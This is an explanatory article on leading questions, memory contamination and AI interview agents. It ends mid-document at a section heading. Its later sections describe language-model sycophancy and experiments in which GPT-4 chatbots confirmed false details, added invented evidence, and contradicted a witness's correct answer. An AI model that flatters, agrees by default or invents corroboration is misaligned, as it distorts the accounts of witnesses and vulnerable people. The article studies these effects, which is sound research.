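# Leading questions and suggestibility when AI systems interview vulnerable people

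## How questions change what people report

A leading question suggests its answer or contains a detail the interviewee has not given. Lawyers and police officers have long worried about such questions, and psychologists have run experiments on them since the early twentieth century. The subject now includes AI, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can conduct interviews, taking in each answer before choosing the next question. An AI system that does this is called an interview agent.

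Suppose a seven-year-old has watched a man lift a bag from a park bench and walk off with it. An interviewer asks the leading question "Did the man push the lady when he stole her bag?", and the child says only "yes". The interviewer introduced the push, and nobody who reads the record later can tell whether the child saw one. Researchers speak of contamination when details in an account came from the interviewer rather than the interviewee's own memory. If the interviewer had begun with "Tell me what happened in the park", the child might have answered that a man took the bag off the bench and a lady shouted. This is an invitation, an open prompt that lets the interviewee choose what to tell, and every detail in that answer would have come from the child.

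### The misinformation effect

In one of the experiments that founded the modern field, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes. After each film, the students described the accident and answered a list of questions. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine read the same question with a different verb. The average estimate was 31.8 mph for "contacted", 34.0 for "hit", 38.1 for "bumped", 39.3 for "collided" and 40.8 for "smashed". The verb affected the estimates more than the real speed did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimates were 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40 mph crashes. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* reports these results.

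The verb in a question could change a speed estimate without changing anyone's memory, since a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph may choose 40 on hearing "smashed". Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film containing a four-second crash. Fifty were asked about speed with the verb "smashed", fifty were asked with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all the students were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates explain only part of the gap. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

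*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) tested the effect of questions containing false details in four experiments with 490 people. In one, 150 students watched a video of a car accident and then answered a question about the speed of a white sports car. For half of them, the question included the words "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the rest. In another experiment, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class and then answered a question about whether the group's leader was male. The question referred to either "the four" or "the twelve" demonstrators. A week later, students who had been asked about four estimated the size of the group at 6.40 on average, and those asked about twelve estimated it at 8.85. A tenth of each group repeated the number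 from their question, but the averages still differed without them, at 6.67 and 8.50.

Loftus's last experiment compared a question that falsely presupposed an object was in a film with a plain question about the same object. Some participants read "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", some read "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and some read neither. Across five such objects, none of which were in the film, the share of participants who claimed a week later to have seen them was 29.2% after the presupposition, 15.6% after the plain question and 8.4% with no earlier question. The smaller rise after the plain question should concern interviewers because that question looks neutral. If that rise is real, merely raising a possibility can make people more likely to report it later.

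When false information about an event changes how a person later reports it, psychologists call this the misinformation effect. The wording of a question can also change what people report about their own lives, which matters for patients. In earlier work that Loftus describes in the same paper, 40 people answered questions about headaches in what they believed was market research. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 a week. When "occasionally" replaced "frequently", the average was 0.7.

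More than four in five of the students who had read about the barn resisted the suggestion and said they had not seen it. But the participants in these experiments were mostly university students who had watched a short film with nothing at stake, and memory is often less reliable in real interviews. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews five decades of later work and describes several conditions that make people more susceptible. One is a long delay before the false information arrives, because people whose memory has faded are worse at noticing discrepancies. Another is repetition. Viewers of a filmed burglary who were given the same false details three times during questioning accepted them more readily than viewers who were given them once. Military personnel who had just gone through a harsh 30-minute interrogation in a training exercise also accepted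 false details about it, despite their training. A crime victim may have been frightened during the event and may give several interviews about it over months.

### Changed memory and compliance

A false "yes" can result from source confusion or compliance. In source confusion, the person loses track of where a detail came from. According to the source-monitoring framework, which *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* summarises, people store memories with information about when, where and how they acquired them, and at recall they work out the origin of what comes to mind. They can get this wrong and remember a barn mentioned in a questionnaire as one they saw in the film. In compliance, the person knows, or half knows, that the answer has no basis but gives it anyway, to please the interviewer or to end the interview.

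The same witness can be confused by questions and also knowingly overstate her certainty to help the people asking them. Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, describe a Texas murder case in which a girl testified that she had seen the defendant with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. Her mother had told her many times that he was a bad man, and adults had interviewed her repeatedly. Years later she took back her testimony. She swore that all the questions had confused her, and that she had claimed to be certain when she was not "because I wanted to help the adults". She made the statement 12 days before the man was due to be executed, and he eventually went free.

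Leichtman and Ceci designed an experiment to test the two elements of that case, a bad reputation and repeated suggestive interviews. A stranger called Sam Stone visited the day-care classes of 176 children aged three to six, said hello, walked round the room and left after about two minutes. Some classes heard stories about his clumsiness during the month before the visit. Others had four weekly interviews after it, in which interviewers asked questions that assumed he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear, such as whether he had done it on purpose or by accident. A third group had both the stories and the interviews, and a control group had neither. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked each child to tell everything that had happened, then asked about the book and the bear, then asked whether the child had seen Sam Stone do it, and finally challenged the child gently by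 saying, "You didn't really see him do this, did you?"

Three- and four-year-olds who had heard the stories and been given the suggestive interviews blamed Sam Stone for a misdeed in 72% of their answers. The figure fell to 44% when the interviewer asked whether they had seen it, and to 21% when the interviewer challenged them. With suggestive interviews alone, the figures were 53%, 35% and 12%, and in the control group they were 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Five- and six-year-olds did better throughout.

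The children who backed down had not necessarily been complying, and the 21% may not have been the only ones whose memory had changed. Some children who gave way at the second step may have believed what adults had told them, and then answered honestly that they had not seen it. The final challenge was also a leading question, in the opposite direction, so a child with a false memory might have yielded to it.

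With adults, warnings give a cleaner test of whether misinformation changes memory or only what people report. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies in which researchers warned participants, immediately before the memory test, that they had or might have seen or heard false information. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect by more than half. A warning given that late can change how people search their memory and what they choose to report, but it cannot restore a lost memory, so many participants must still have been able to recall the original detail. Blank and Launay note, however, that a small but reliable effect remains even when researchers leave the suggested detail off the list of answers, so that participants choose between the true detail and a new false one and gain nothing by going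 along with the suggestion.

Outside the laboratory, few interviewers can give the strongest of these warnings, because they do not know which details are false. Spearing, Mah and colleagues tested instructions meant for real witnesses and found that they can help (*Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*).

Whether a later interviewer can get an accurate account depends on whether the witness merely complied with a suggestion or now confuses it with a memory. A witness who merely complied still has the original memory. An interviewer who opens with an invitation to talk and makes it clear that "I don't know" is a good answer may well recover it, though the file will then hold two conflicting statements. A witness with source confusion sincerely repeats the false detail to anyone, perhaps without a prompt, so even a faultless second interview does not undo a bad first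 one. In the Sam Stone study, 46% of the younger children who had had both treatments volunteered a misdeed when a new interviewer invited them to talk, while no child in the control group did.

Adults cannot reliably tell which children are reporting accurately. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three of the children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The audience rated the least accurate child as the most credible and the child who got everything right as the least credible. Three hand-picked videos cannot show what misled the viewers, but more than 1,500 mental health professionals who later watched the same videos did no better than chance either.

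### The question types in child interviewing

Because nobody can reliably remove suggested details from an account afterwards, specialists in child interviewing concentrate on the questions, which they sort by how much information the interviewer supplies. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) set out five types in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*. The table below applies them to the bag in the park.

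| Type | What it is | Example | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | An open prompt that lets the child choose what to tell | "Tell me everything that happened." | The longest, most detailed and most accurate answers |
| Cued invitation | An open prompt about something the child has already mentioned | "You said a lady shouted. Tell me more about that." | More detail on one topic, still in the child's own words |
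| Directive | A who, what, when or where question about something the child has mentioned | "Where was the bag?" | Narrower answers, generally accurate |
| Option-posing | A question that takes yes, no or one of the offered options for an answer | "Was the man young or old?" | Very short answers, more guessing, lower accuracy |
| Suggestive | A question that adds a detail or implies the answer the interviewer wants | "He pushed her, didn't he?" | The highest risk of false answers, in this interview and later ones |

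The usual forensic term for a leading question is "suggestive." Whether a question is suggestive depends on both its wording and what came before it. "Where did he push her?" is a directive question if the child has already described a push, but a suggestive one if the interviewer is the first to mention it. Anyone grading an interview by a person or a computer therefore has to read the transcript from the start and track who introduced each detail.

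A child can answer an option-posing question such as "Was it day or night?" without remembering anything, and a guess will be right half the time, so the interviewer learns little from the answer about whether the child knows. The true answer may also be missing from the options. Researchers commonly class invitations and other open prompts as recommended questions, and option-posing, suggestive and similar questions as non-recommended. Sun and colleagues count directive questions as recommended, though they advise interviewers to use them only when open prompts have failed to produce the needed information.

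Interviewers can rarely rely on invitations alone, though. Young children's free recall is accurate but sparse, and Lee and Shin (2025), in *Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport*, point out that it may not give a court enough information when the child is the only source. The standard advice, as given in *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices*, a survey of Dutch child protection workers, is to use open prompts for as long as they bring out relevant material and only then ask directive questions.

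### The NICHD protocol and the cognitive interview

The best-known script for keeping interviewers to that order is the NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody* credits it with the strongest research base of any protocol for interviewing children about maltreatment. The review *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* divides it into ten phases.

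The interviewer begins with an introduction, explains the purpose of the interview, and goes through ground rules, such as the difference between truth and lies. The interviewer then builds rapport and runs a practice round, in which the child describes a recent harmless event in detail. The interviewer raises the matter under investigation only after this practice, and asks the child to describe it through free recall. After an optional break, the interviewer asks focused questions about anything still missing, following each with an open prompt to return the child to free recall. The interviewer then asks how the matter first came out (disclosure), closes the interview, and finishes on a neutral topic.

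The early phases, which can look like small talk, prepare the child for an unusual conversation. Adults usually quiz children about things the adults already know, but in the practice round the child learns that this adult does not know the answer and wants a long one. Lee and Shin compared two ways of preparing 60 Korean children for questions about a play session: building rapport through open questions, and training with picture cards that show what kinds of detail to report. Among five- and six-year-olds, the rapport group scored 0.09 on the study's measure of suggestibility, against 0.19 for the picture-card group. Among seven- and eight-year-olds the difference was negligible (0.03 and 0.05). The study had no group without preparation, so its results do not show how much better either method is than none.

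The first version of the protocol paid little attention to the child's feelings. Morlat and Alison (2026), in *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases*, describe how this led to a revised version with a friendlier opening and guidance on making supportive remarks without suggesting answers. Interviewers who use it build rapport before they explain the ground rules, and they remain supportive throughout, over several sessions if necessary. They have to support the child without approving of particular answers. Such approval is confirmatory feedback, a reaction that indicates to the interviewee that an answer was right, useful or expected, and it can distort an account much as a question can.

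For adults, the nearest equivalent is the cognitive interview, which the American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s. It is based on the idea that if one way of trying to recall a memory fails, another may work. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, including its sounds, the weather and their own mood at the time, and to report everything, however trivial or incomplete. The witness may then go through the events again in a different order, or describe them from another person's position. These techniques help witnesses search their memory without suggesting what they should remember. Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, recommend the cognitive interview for older witnesses, together with questions that ask where a memory came from.

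### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

Suggestibility, or how readily a person accepts information or answers suggested by an interviewer, varies a good deal from person to person. The most widely used test is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1984. He later added a parallel version that uses a different story.

The examiner reads a short story aloud, and the person repeats as much of it as they can remember. About 50 minutes later they recall it again. The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. If the story mentions no coat, for example, a misleading question might be whether the thief's coat was black or brown. The yield score, from 0 to 15, is the number of misleading questions the person gives way to. The examiner then says firmly that the person has made a number of errors, even if they have made none,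 and that they must go through the questions once more and should try to be more accurate. The examiner repeats all 20 questions, and the shift score, from 0 to 20, is the number of answers that clearly change. Someone who gives way to six misleading questions in the first round and changes four answers after the criticism has a yield of 6, a shift of 4 and a total of 10.

The two scores appear to measure different things. Mastroberardino and Marucci (2013), in *Interrogative suggestibility*, used the second version of the scale to examine whether people who went along with a suggestion had come to believe it. They concluded that the first-round yield score may reflect both real acceptance of the suggested material and compliance, while the shift score mostly reflects compliance. A high total can therefore come from absorbing false details into memory or from giving in to an examiner's disapproval,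 and Mastroberardino and Marucci suggest adding a task in which people say where each detail came from. The second round repeats the questions from the first, and people change their answers because of the interviewer's reaction alone.

Acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes whatever the question, can be mistaken for suggestibility. Researchers detect it by asking pairs of opposite questions. An acquiescent person may agree that it was raining and, a few minutes later, that it was dry. People acquiesce for many reasons, such as not understanding the question or having learned that "yes" keeps others content. Because "yes" counts as yielding on many misleading questions, acquiescence can raise a person's yield score even when they have absorbed nothing from the suggestion.

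### Who counts as vulnerable

Legal definitions start from age and disability. Morlat and Alison note that child victims count as vulnerable until they are 18, purely because of their age, and that the law in England and Wales also covers witnesses whose mental disorder, learning disability or physical disability would reduce the quality of their evidence. Psychologists look for the reasons behind these categories. Suggestion affects some groups more than others, and for different reasons. Some people, including young children, have weaker memories to check a suggestion against. Wylie and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that older adults are more susceptible to misleading information than young adults, and more so the older they are. Loftus and colleagues add that people with lower scores on intelligence tests accept more misinformation, although even people with extraordinary memories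 for their own lives accept about as much as anyone else. Other people are vulnerable because of their situation. A crime victim may depend on the interviewer to be believed, and a patient may depend on theirs for treatment, which makes it risky to contradict them. A person with a cognitive disability may face both problems and also be used to agreeing with professionals after years of doing so.

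### Sycophancy in language models

Just as interviewees may go along with the people interviewing them, language models tend to agree with, flatter or validate the person they are talking to, which is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model praises a poem when the user claims to have written it, but finds faults in the same poem when the user claims to dislike it. It may also abandon a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?", much like a person with a high shift score.

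Much of this comes from training on human approval. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores answers by how much raters would like them. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters can check some facts, but on many questions they cannot, and in those cases an answer that agrees with them has an advantage over one that does not.

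Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a model's regular behaviour. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good. Its score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training raises the score while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would now agree about 88% of the time.

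In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one likely cause. Developers can also train against this tendency, for example by telling raters to reward accuracy over agreement, and models differ in how much of it remains.

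In an interview, the two tendencies could reinforce each other. Suppose a witness wonders aloud whether the man might have had a knife. An agreeable interviewer treats this as information and asks what the man did with the knife. The question now presupposes the witness's own guess, in the same grammatical form as Loftus's question about the barn.

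## The case that agreeable chatbots contaminate accounts

When a witness wonders aloud about a knife and the interviewer takes up the idea, the witness gets a little approval along with the next question. The researchers most worried about AI interviewers think that this approval does damage apart from the wording of the questions, and that language models give it too freely. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab hold this view, and ran their experiments with Elizabeth Loftus, who devised the barn question. Rebecca Milne, who helped run a national evaluation of police interviewing in England and Wales in 2001, and the forensic psychologist Brandon May share it.

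### Praise after an identification

Approval that follows an answer seems to come too late to affect it. Courts reasoned this way about line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people or photographs. Wells, Olson and Charman observe in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003) that courts had long worried about what a witness might hear before a line-up but had shown no concern about what the witness might hear afterwards.

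Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested that assumption in a 1998 experiment, which Laura Smalarz and Wells describe in Court Review, a journal for American judges. They showed 352 people a video of a crime and then a line-up that did not include the culprit. All 352 picked somebody, so all were wrong. The experimenter told some of them "Good, you identified the suspect" and said nothing to others. The people who heard the praise later recalled being more certain at the time of their choice than those who heard nothing. They also recalled getting a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention to his face, although the remark came too late to have improved either.

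*The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) pooled experiments with 7,000 participants in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, and found large effects across laboratories and methods. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides on eyewitness research, puts the effect at 0.98 standard deviations for both remembered certainty and willingness to testify in court, 0.58 for the quality of the view and 0.48 for attention. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.98 means the average witness who heard the praise remembers being more certain than about 84% of those who heard nothing.

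Wells and Bradfield propose that people form little memory of how sure they were or how well they saw, so when somebody asks later, they work it out from what they know. A witness who believes she picked the right man infers that she must have had a good view of him. In a second experiment, Wells and Bradfield had witnesses think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before hearing the feedback, and the effect largely disappeared.

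Delay did not protect against the effect of feedback in a study of 253 students who had wrongly identified a man from a video. Wells, Olson and Charman gave some students the feedback at once and others 48 hours later, and also varied when the students answered questions about their experience. Only confirming feedback distorted the students' reports. Those told they had picked the wrong person gave much the same reports as those told nothing, which suggests that agreement is the reaction to worry about.

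Jurors rely heavily on how certain a witness seems, but praise raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Smalarz and Wells report that DNA tests had by then exonerated 267 convicted people in the United States, that 203 of the cases involved a mistaken identification, and that those witnesses were certain. The effect also occurs outside studies of students watching videos. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports on 134 witnesses to real crimes who viewed line-ups in the United Kingdom and answered questions about their memory before and after they learned whether they had chosen the suspect.

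These experiments concern what witnesses say about their own certainty and viewpoint. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and colleagues tested whether approval can also add events to a memory. Participants watched a film clip, then an interviewer asked about things that had never happened in it and insisted on an answer, so they had to make something up. Psychologists call this forced confabulation. The interviewer confirmed some of the inventions as correct and acknowledged the others neutrally. A week later, participants falsely remembered some of the events they had knowingly invented, and did so more often and more confidently when the interviewer had confirmed them. One to two months after the interview, they were also more likely to bring up confirmed inventions unprompted.

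### The robbery experiment

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, combined misleading questions like Loftus's with confirmatory feedback like Zaragoza's, supplied by a language model. They recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store. The participants then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes to create a delay before the next stage.

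The control group of 50 participants had no interview. The other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although neither robber had one. Fifty people answered in an online form. Another 50 answered in a chat window, where what they understood to be an AI police chatbot asked the questions from a script and moved on after each answer. The last 50 got the same questions from a chatbot that also reacted to their answers, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the reactions.

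The researchers instructed GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence", or something similar, if it was correct or if it accepted one of the five false details. They also told the model to add details of its own often, and sometimes to stress how much the point mattered. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera and the car, the chatbot said the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

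All 200 participants then answered 25 follow-up questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted an answer about any of the five false details as a false memory if it fell on the "yes" side of the midpoint. A week later, 194 participants answered the same questions.

| Group in the experiment by Chan and colleagues | Between the video and the test | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
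|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 25 questions in an online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | The same questions in a chat window | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | The same questions, plus GPT-4's reactions | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each group differs from the one above it in roughly one respect, so comparing the same-day figures gives a rough estimate of what each change added. Misleading questions in a form added 10.8 percentage points to the control group's rate. Putting those questions in a chat window, under the name of a police chatbot, added 5.2 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.59). GPT-4's reactions added a further 9.6 points (P = 0.04). On these figures, an interviewer's reactions to the answers can do nearly as much harm as the misleading questions.

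The percentages are shares of the misleading items. Participants in the generative chatbot group accepted an average of 1.82 false details out of five, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues also describe this figure in places as the share of users whom the chatbot misled, and news reports could easily repeat that description. But the average doesn't show how many participants were misled, and most of them could have accepted at least one false detail.

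### What the reactions contained

The case against agreeable chatbots rests mainly on the 9.6-point difference, which is a rough estimate. The scripted group averaged 1.34 false memories (standard deviation 1.28) and the generative group 1.82 (standard deviation 1.24). With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √((1.28² + 1.24²)/50), or about 0.25 of a false memory, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 19 points. The experiment gives reason to believe that the reactions increased false memories, but the true effect could be slight or twice as large as the one observed.

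The chatbot also did more than agree with participants. When asked about the tattoo, one participant said, correctly, that they were not sure any robber had one. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. In the follow-up questions, the participant reported having seen a tattoo. A merely sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there was no tattoo and perhaps strengthened an accurate memory. Some part of the 9.6 points therefore comes from contradiction backed by invented evidence, and the published comparison cannot separate that part from the effect of approval.

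Repetition strengthens a suggestion and may account for another part. Participants in the scripted group read each false detail once before the test, while those in the generative group often read it again in the chatbot's reaction, with additions. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot's apparent authority contributes, but their data offer little support for this, since participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy did not form noticeably more false memories.

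The study's main limit is that the researchers wrote both the misleading questions and the instruction to agree and reinforce. GPT-4 did not choose any of the questions, so the chatbot was not fully an interview agent. The experiment shows how such a system affects people, but not how often a model would behave this way without instructions. The study also had no group that answered neutral questions and then received agreeable reactions, the combination a well-meaning police force would be most likely to produce by accident.

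### A week later

The rate of false memories in the generative chatbot group barely changed, from 36.4% on the day to 36.8% a week later. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that a chatbot plants unusually stable memories. But the gap between this group and the others narrowed over the week. The control group's rate nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 20.4%, so the generative chatbot group went from having 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group to 1.8 times as many.

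The test itself probably caused some of the control group's rise. Every participant got follow-up questions about the false details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so the control participants had read about the tattoo a week before the retest. Merely asking may have been enough to plant the detail, as with Loftus's plain question about the school bus. If so, suggestion had also affected the control group by the retest, and the gap of 16.4 points understates how far the chatbot had moved people from an undisturbed memory.

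The gap between the two chatbots, which isolates the effect of their reactions, narrowed only slightly, from 9.6 points to 8.4. This is a reason to doubt that a second interview would correct the errors. Participants answered the retest in a separate online survey, with no chatbot to please, so any pressure to comply should have eased. They may still have reported what they had come to believe about the robbery instead of what they remembered seeing. A warning just before the retest that some earlier questions had contained false details would have helped distinguish belief from memory, but the experiment did not include one.

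Participants in the generative chatbot group also scored about twice as high as the control group for confidence in their false memories, 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. The measure makes this comparison hard to interpret. An answer counted as a false memory only if it was at least one point above the middle of the answer scale, so every false memory had a confidence score of at least 1. The control group could average 0.475 only if people without false memories were counted as zeros. The difference therefore reflects, at least partly, that more people in the chatbot group had a false memory. On the day of the video, the generative chatbot group did not differ reliably in confidence from the survey group or the scripted group. After a week, it scored higher than the scripted group, at 1.12 against 0.79. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups on both occasions.

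Participants who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, as did those with more experience of AI technology in general and those more interested in crime investigations. The first two findings seem to conflict, but Chan and colleagues suggest that people can know a good deal about AI without having learned to distrust a chatbot. The analysis included 17 factors and only 200 people, so these patterns need to be replicated before anyone uses them to decide who can safely talk to a chatbot. Age made no detectable difference, but all the participants were adults.

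### Why a witness might believe a chatbot that always agrees

A witness who treats a chatbot's agreement as evidence can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks there is a 60% chance the robbers came by car, and she believes the chatbot is an independent source that is right 80% of the time. When it agrees with her, she multiplies her odds of 3 to 2 by 4 and gets 6 to 1, or about 86%. If the chatbot mentions the car again later and she counts that as new confirmation, her odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%.

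The chatbot would have agreed just as readily if she had said that the robbers came on foot. Its agreement is therefore not evidence about the robbery, and she should still be only 60% confident. Her only mistake is a false assumption about where the chatbot's replies come from, which careful people will also make if nobody tells them otherwise. A phrase such as "in line with the evidence" encourages this assumption by implying that the police have records and that the chatbot has checked them.

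Human interviewers also nod and say "good", but good training teaches them to stop, and a witness can sometimes see that an officer is only being kind. The worry about language models is that they tend to agree by default. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or something illegal. The models were responding to what users had done, however, and a model that approves of a user's conduct will not necessarily confirm a witness's account of a robbery. If a model does tend to agree with witnesses, it can do so in every interview it conducts, while a careless officer affects only his own cases.

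### False details in ordinary conversation

A chatbot can also contaminate an account without questioning anyone. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, studied chatbots that mix false statements into otherwise accurate conversations. They had 180 people read an article and divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further, two read either an honest or a misleading summary, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot.

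*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that each group had 36 people and that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the United Kingdom. The model was GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, ten genuine and five false, had appeared in the original article. They could also answer "unsure".

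People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest genuine ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. In both accounts, the summary did less harm than the chatbot, but in the robbery experiment, moving the questions from a form to a chat window had made no reliable difference. One possible reason is that the scripted chatbot in that experiment only asked questions, whereas the misleading one discussed the material with people and could include false points in its replies.

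The most useful comparison for interviewing is between the honest and misleading chatbots. Both groups discussed the same articles with GPT-4o, but the people who talked to the honest chatbot accepted fewer false points. Talking to a language model is therefore not enough to cause the damage, which depends on what the model adds to the conversation. An interview agent that never introduced a detail would avoid contaminating accounts in this way.

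The confidence results differ from those of the robbery experiment. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest groups, and they had the lowest confidence overall. A false detail may convince some people that something happened when it did not, and may make others doubt their accurate memories. That doubt is also a problem for investigators, because a hesitant witness may leave out a true detail. The participants were tested immediately on an article that meant little to them, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people remember a frightening event over months.

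The MIT Media Lab group presents these two experiments alongside a third on AI-edited photographs, and claims that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". In the third experiment, AI-generated videos made from altered photographs roughly doubled false recollections compared with the unedited originals. The three experiments support the claim that AI systems can distort memory, but they cannot show that this capacity is unprecedented, because none of them included a person who asked the same questions and gave the same reactions. Human interviewers have done a great deal of damage without AI, as in the study where children blamed Sam Stone.

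### Agreement with a freely given account

Milne and May make a claim that bears more directly on interviews. In 2026 they reported in The Conversation, a website where academics present their research to the public, that sycophantic AI systems can significantly reduce the accuracy of people's recall and increase the errors in it. These systems validate and elaborate on a person's account instead of simply receiving it. Milne and May describe this as ongoing research and give no sample size, procedure or figures, so for now their finding is weaker evidence than the robbery experiment, and readers cannot tell whether the effect is larger or smaller than 9.6 points.

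If this finding holds up, it closes one of the gaps that Chan and colleagues left. Their chatbot reacted to answers that misleading questions had already distorted, so a defender of AI interviewing can reply that the remedy is to ask better questions. This finding would mean that elaborating on a witness's own account does harm even after a perfectly open question. For example, a witness says that the man had something in his hand, and the chatbot replies that this must have been terrifying and that a weapon would explain why everyone froze. The chatbot has introduced a weapon while expressing sympathy, without asking a leading question.

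For vulnerable interviewees, this possibility is the most troubling part of the case, because many people would want a machine to be warm when it talks to a frightened child or a patient. Milne and May call the effects on children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities an urgent unknown. They also do not know whether errors accumulate when one AI system interviews a witness and others transcribe or summarise her account. In the example above, a summary might record a weapon, and the next interviewer, human or machine, could then ask the witness about it in good faith.

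## The case that machines can question people better than people do

Researchers who see promise in machine interviewers start from the fact that Chan and colleagues did not compare their chatbot with a police officer. Few children or crime victims are interviewed as the guidelines recommend. They are more likely to get a busy professional who soon turns to closed questions, and some wait months even for that. A machine could do better than this, without being a brilliant interviewer, if it kept to open prompts, did not comment on the answers and was available at any hour.

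### How trained people question children

Under Norway's national interview model, police learn to encourage free recall and avoid closed and suggestive questions. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* (Johnson, Grung and colleagues, 2025) examined 256 interviews that these officers conducted with children aged two to six between 2015 and 2017, all in cases that went to prosecution. Of the officers' 39,483 prompts about the suspected abuse, 1,065 (2.7%) were invitations. Only 43 of these were broad, such as "Tell me what happened", and 224 interviews had no broad invitation. In the other 32, the first one came at about the 123rd prompt on average.

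In these interviews, children gave relevant details in response to about 70% of the broad invitations and 83% of the cued ones, although many interviewers believe that young children cannot answer open prompts. When an officer followed one cued invitation with another, the child added something relevant 93% of the time, compared with 26% when the officer switched to an option-posing question. Officers may have reserved invitations for talkative children, which would exaggerate the difference. Nobody could check whether the answers were true.

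The question just before a child first mentions abuse matters most, because it can plant the allegation. *"And Then He Hit Me." Disclosure Patterns in Forensic Interviews* reports on 131 children aged three to six. A suggestive question came immediately before the first disclosure in 28% of cases, and an option-posing question in another 14%. Only one disclosure followed an invitation, and that invitation was the 110th prompt in the interview.

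Practice is better in some places. In *Taking stock*, a field study of interviews with children in New Zealand, 22% of prompts were open-ended and very few were suggestive, although interviewers turned to narrower questions very early. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* found that about half of police officers' questions were of recommended types, but these included directive questions and short encouragements to continue. Of the 82 recommended prompts in an average interview, fewer than eight were invitations.

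### Why training wears off

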